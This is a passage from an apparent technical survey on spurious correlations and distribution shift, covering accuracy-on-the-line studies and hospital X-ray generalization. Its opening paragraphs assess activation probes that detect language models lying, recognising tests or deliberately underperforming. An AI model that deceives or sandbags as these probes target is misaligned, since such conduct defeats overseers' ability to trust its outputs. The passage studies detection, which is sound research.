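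The intended labels are debatable, because a user's request rewritten as a four-option question looks exactly like a test, while a line of dialogue hardly looks like one. Devbunova interprets the second probe's success as evidence that it learned the purpose of a prompt. But the probe was trained and tested on prompts from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognize each source instead. Testing it on prompts from a fifth source would better show which of the two it learned.

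In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a simple classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases in the text detected harmful requests with 84% to 100% accuracy, close to that of probes trained on model activations from the same data. High held-out accuracy for such a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model represents harmfulness internally.

The evidence on deception probes is less complete. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to detect lies about geography, and the probe then separated lies from honest answers about science and history perfectly (AUC 1.0). But all three topics used the same prompt template for lying, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

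*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested probes on kinds of deception they had not been trained on. Their AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on a test of deliberate underperformance. Probes trained directly on those tests scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the activations contained information that the transferred probes did not use. Without a text-only baseline for the same tests, it is unclear how much of even the higher scores came from the wording of the prompts.

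## Comparisons across many models and across hospitals

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed or removed a nuisance on purpose. Other researchers have compared held-out accuracy with accuracy on new data for large collections of models, or for models moved from one hospital to another, without controlling which features changed. The shifts in these comparisons are closer to those people meet in practice, but it is harder to tell what caused the results.

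### Accuracy on the line

For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. They used five training datasets and tested each model on held-out data and on one or more shifted test sets. They plotted each model's held-out accuracy against its accuracy under shift. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

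This line runs across different models with the two distributions fixed, whereas the line in the theory section follows a single model as the agreement rate changes.

The line is straightest on a *probit* scale, which replaces each accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches differences near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors.

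The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for on this scale:

| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photographs from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
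| ImageNet | The new ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects (rendered objects) | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras), pre-trained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy usually fell after the shift, but by a predictable amount. On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy after the shift. Someone choosing between two such models could safely pick the one with the higher held-out accuracy.

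Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this happens. Each class is a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the classes by $\alpha$, multiplies the spread of the clouds by $\gamma$, and also moves the class centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{te}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{tr}).$$

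If $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, a model with 95% held-out accuracy scores about 87.5% after the shift, and one with 99% scores about 95%. The random movement has little effect because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the classifier's weights.

That last step requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the model. Reversing a nuisance violates this requirement because a model trained on the original data usually puts weight on that nuisance. The theorem therefore doesn't predict a line for the reversals in earlier sections.

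### Where the line disappears

The clearest exception in the experiments is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. The task is to decide whether a small patch contains tumour tissue. The shifted test set comes from a hospital that supplied no training data, and hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among models with 95% held-out accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced it but did not eliminate it.

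Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs also weakened the relation, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, $R^2$ rose to 0.93, as their theory predicts. The noise was unrelated to the labels, so a weak relation does not by itself show that models rely on a label-related nuisance.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, studied Camelyon17 using ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training. They retrained the last layer of each network with ten new seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, more passes gave slightly higher held-out accuracy and lower accuracy at the new hospital.

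Held-out accuracy varied little in this experiment, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features. These models covered a wider range. As held-out accuracy increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell, although the pattern was clearer for some networks than for others.

They also showed how a study could miss this. When they plotted only the ordinary models with ten passes, with all ten networks on one plot, the points formed a vertical line because the models had similar held-out accuracies but very different accuracies at the new hospital. Discarding every model whose held-out accuracy is below the maximum has a similar effect, because it removes the models that might have done better after the shift.

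Teney and colleagues found an inverse relation between held-out accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift on four of five further datasets, though its strength varied. It was clear on Waterbirds and on classifying research abstracts by subject, with test abstracts from a different period. On CivilComments it was pronounced when they trained the whole network but minimal when they trained only the last layer. On yearbook portraits it appeared only among the most accurate models. On hospital readmissions the relation was mostly positive. They chose the datasets without knowing what they would find, but six datasets are too few to establish how common the inverse relation is in practice.

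### When better held-out accuracy means worse shifted accuracy

The linear formula can produce both patterns. Suppose a model goes by the background on a share $r$ of the images, chosen at random, and by the bird on the rest, where it is right with probability $s$. With an agreement rate of 0.9 in training and 0.1 at test, its accuracies are

$$\text{held-out} = 0.9r + (1 - r)s, \qquad \text{shifted} = 0.1r + (1 - r)s.$$

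Better bird recognition raises both. More reliance on the background raises held-out accuracy only if $s$ is below 0.9, and lowers shifted accuracy whenever $s$ is above 0.1:

| What differs between the two models | Bird accuracy, $s$ | Share decided by background, $r$ | Held-out | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird recognition | 60% | 20% | 66% | 50% |
| | 80% | 20% | 82% | 66% |
| Reliance on the background | 80% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
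| | 80% | 50% | 85% | 45% |
| Reliance on the background, with better bird recognition | 95% | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| | 95% | 50% | 92.5% | 52.5% |

In the last pair, the model that relies on the background does worse on both test sets, so the relation is positive again. The relation reverses only if the background is better evidence than the model's reading of the bird during training and worse evidence at test. If the agreement rate fell only from 0.9 to 0.85, a reversal would require $s$ to lie between 85% and 90%, so mild shifts should rarely produce one.

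Real networks may use the background mainly when the bird is unclear. Even a weaker nuisance can then raise held-out accuracy, as in the blurry-photograph example, so reversals can occur over a wider range than this calculation suggests.

The nuisance doesn't have to reverse, either. A theorem by Teney and colleagues covers linear regression in which a spurious feature equals the target plus noise, and only the amount of noise changes. For example, let $y = x_1 + \epsilon_1$ and $x_2 = y + k\epsilon_2$, where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are independent with variance 1. A model that uses only $x_1$ has an average squared error of 1 for every $k$. If $k = 0.5$ in training, the best model that uses both features has an error of 0.2 on the training distribution. If $k$ rises to 2 at test, that model's error rises to 2.6.

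### Noisy labels and memorization

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests which conditions reverse the positive relation between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift. The first experiment uses coloured handwritten digits, with a binary label for whether the digit is below 5. Sanyal and colleagues changed some of the training labels at random and trained networks of different widths until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The test set had clean labels and a much weaker link between colour and label. Networks with higher held-out accuracy also did better on the test set when there was no label noise or 15% noise, but did worse at 20% and 25%.

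The second experiment uses satellite images of five kinds of site, such as military facilities and smokestacks. In 90% of the training images, the kind of site matched a particular region of the world. The test set was the original FMoW one, without this artificial pairing. About 400 pre-trained networks gave these results:

| Training condition | Relation between held-out and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|
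| Region paired with label, clean labels, all fitted | Positive |
| Region paired with label, noisy labels, all fitted | Negative |
| Region paired with label, noisy labels, not all fitted | Positive but weaker |
| No pairing, noisy labels | Almost none |

The negative relation therefore required all three conditions: a spurious correlation, wrong labels and models that memorized those labels. The experiment used extreme noise, with a probability of 0.5, so it doesn't show how much noise an ordinary dataset would need to produce the same relation.

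The proposed mechanism resembles the memorization of minority groups described earlier. The semantic feature can't explain a wrong label, so the model has to fit it with other features. Sanyal and colleagues call features unrelated to the label "nuisance features", but the word has a different meaning in this report, so "irrelevant features" is clearer here.

Their theorem concerns a linear classifier and a shift that moves only the irrelevant features. Let $n$ be the number of these that the classifier uses, $\tau$ and $M$ its smallest and largest weights on them (ignoring sign), and $C$ the highest score it gives any input. The shift moves each irrelevant feature by a random amount with spread $\sigma$, and $\gamma$ measures how far the average movement goes against the classifier's weights. If $\tau\gamma n$ is at least $C$, an input that the classifier labels positive changes to negative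 with probability at least

$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{n\,(\tau\gamma - C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

When $C = 1$, $\tau = M = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, at least 57% of the positive predictions change with 60 irrelevant features, and at least 92% change with 80. Each feature shifts only slightly on average, but these average shifts all push the score in the same direction, while the random variation largely cancels.

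In a simulation with 20% of the training labels flipped, more training data made the classifier use more irrelevant features, and held-out accuracy rose but accuracy under shift fell. With clean labels, both rose. However, the simulation shifted the test data directly against each trained classifier's own weights, which is harsher than any shift likely to occur in a new setting. As the researchers turned the shift towards a direction perpendicular to the weights, the relation between the two accuracies became positive again. This agrees with the theory of Miller and colleagues, in which a shift in a random direction has little effect.

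### How well the evidence supports the explanation

The satellite experiment is good evidence that reliance on a nuisance can cause the reversal, because removing the pairing removed the negative relation. The last-layer experiments of Izmailov and colleagues support the other half of the explanation, since worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds tracked held-out accuracy only after retraining. After retraining, the networks presumably differed mostly in how well they recognized birds.

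Sanyal and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations are not enough to cause a trade-off without label noise, which seems to conflict with the trade-off Teney and colleagues found on Waterbirds without adding any. The formula may reconcile these results, since the trade-off depends on whether the nuisance helps prediction on the training distribution. It can help because the labels are noisy or because the network recognizes birds imperfectly.

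The explanation is plausible for Camelyon17, since staining differs between hospitals. It is unproven, though, because Teney and colleagues leave open whether the models at the two ends of the trade-off rely on different features. The straight lines on natural shifts are even weaker evidence. They would appear if models differed mainly in their use of semantic features, but also if the shift barely changed how any nuisance relates to the label.

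### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

Research on *domain generalization* aims to train models that do well in settings absent from the training data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets under the same conditions and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best published results. This is also puzzling, because if ordinary training exploits spurious correlations, methods designed to avoid them should have done better.

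Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are flawed. Many popular benchmarks show accuracy on the line, and ordinary training often achieves the highest shifted accuracy on many of them. They attribute both results to test sets that don't include harmful changes in spurious correlations. If they are right, such benchmarks are poor tests of robustness to spurious correlations, however much accuracy drops on them. The calculation above shows how this could happen, since a model loses little accuracy when a nuisance stays nearly as reliable as before.

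The argument affects how to read a positive relation, but it doesn't show that harmful shifts are common outside benchmarks. If researchers kept only test sets on which ordinary training fails, its failure on them would be a result of how they were selected. Separate evidence would still be needed that such shifts are likely at a hospital or a wildlife camera. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen makes the more limited claim that some critical situations require models to be more robust to spurious correlations.

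Average accuracy can also hide a harmful shift. Suppose 80% of the test images have ordinary backgrounds and 20% have misleading ones. One model scores 80% on the ordinary images and 60% on the misleading ones, for an average of 76%. Another scores 90% and 40%, for an average of 80%. The second model has the higher average but is 20 points worse on the misleading images.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such subsets with a method called OODSelect. Across widely used benchmarks, they find subsets in which accuracy on the line breaks down, although the full test set shows a strong positive relation. A search through thousands of examples could turn up some exceptions by chance, but the paper describes the subsets as semantically coherent, which makes chance a less likely explanation.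 The relation may still break down in a subset because of something other than a nuisance, such as mislabelled images.

*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a moon-shaped relation between models' accuracies on different predefined subpopulations when the data contain a spurious correlation. The paper also examines predicting shifted accuracy without labels. When accuracy on the line holds, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows the same line, so the line can be fitted from unlabelled data. With a spurious correlation, the agreement curve lies above the accuracy curve, so agreement overestimates shifted accuracy.

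This fits the results of Yu and colleagues, whose agreement-based predictions ranked models poorly on Waterbirds and CheXpert. The rank correlation ranged from 0.68 to 0.92 within single categories of PACS.

### Pneumonia detection in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They also tested them on X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana. There were 158,323 X-rays in total. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two sites. The table gives the AUC on images from patients who were not in the training data:

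| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Performance was significantly lower at an outside hospital in three of five comparisons. The network trained on both collections had the largest drop, from 0.931 to 0.815.

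Much of the network's combined AUC of 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. Within each hospital, the network did no better than one trained only on that hospital's images. Mount Sinai supplied roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set but about a fifth of the other images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. This nuisance-only baseline shows that the combined AUC is a poor measure of how well the network detects pneumonia.

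The hospital is also easy to identify from an X-ray. A separate network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. Metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient were a strong clue but not essential. In a sample of NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were individually enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence. This helps explain why cropping out the border made so little difference in the constructed X-ray reversal.

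The problem remains even when a network is trained and tested within one hospital. Another network could distinguish Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%).

To test whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of each set had pneumonia, but the cases were divided differently between the hospitals. The third column below is calculated from the published rates and gives the AUC from ranking by hospital alone:

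| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Held-out AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The networks rank in exactly the opposite order on the two tests, as we would expect from the linear formula when models differ mainly in their reliance on a nuisance. By contrast, among the three networks in the earlier table, those that scored higher on their own held-out data also scored higher in Indiana. Those three networks differed in the amount and variety of their training data as well as in the nuisance.

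Neither ordering is certain. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so those scores are very uncertain. For the balanced set, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.645 to 0.819, which includes the Indiana scores of all but the last network. The mixture of cases in the held-out tests also differed from one network to the next. The widening gap between held-out and outside performance is better established. The difference was significant for all four unbalanced sets but not for the balanced one.

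### Several differences at once

A drop in a network's score between hospitals could come from the patients, the labels, the equipment or all three. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average, compared with 47 at NIH and 50 in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients, who were often too ill to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. A lower score might mean that the network relied on marks specific to the hospital where it was trained, or that mild pneumonia is harder to see.

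The sites also defined pneumonia differently. In Indiana, people assigned the labels after reading the radiologists' reports. The other two sites used software, and Mount Sinai's software counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Zech and colleagues point out that a model can even do better at an outside hospital if the labels there are cleaner.

A model with a high AUC can still give probabilities that are far too high or low for a new hospital. The study's calibration slopes, which should be 1, ranged from 0.047 to 10.4. The researchers reset the decision threshold for each test set to catch 95% of the pneumonia cases, which a hospital couldn't do without labelled images of its own.

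Newer comparisons have the same difficulty. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* (2023) compares four networks that separate healthy children from those with bacterial or viral pneumonia, using a public dataset from Guangzhou and data from a hospital in Hainan. The average F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are right, was up to 0.19 lower on the Hainan data. For viral pneumonia, one network's score was 0.32 lower. The paper calls the performance on public datasets spurious, but the Hainan labels were based on pathogen tests as well as X-rays and symptoms, so the task may have been harder. The same network scored highest for every class on both datasets, so either dataset would have led to the same choice of model.

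Results also vary between outside hospitals. Zech and colleagues cite a large study of eye disease in which AUCs at outside hospitals ranged from 0.889 to 0.983, so a test at just one of them could have given too good or too bad an impression.

In their engineered sets, they isolated one difference by choosing which patients to include. This changed how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, while the two hospitals, the scanners and the labelling rules stayed the same. The method only works for recorded differences that vary within the data.

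As with the skin-lesion collections, good accuracy at other hospitals does not rule out that a network relies on a nuisance the hospitals share. If the sickest patients get portable X-rays everywhere, a network can use the signs of a portable scanner and stay accurate across hospitals. Its accuracy would drop at a hospital that began using portable scanners for everyone.
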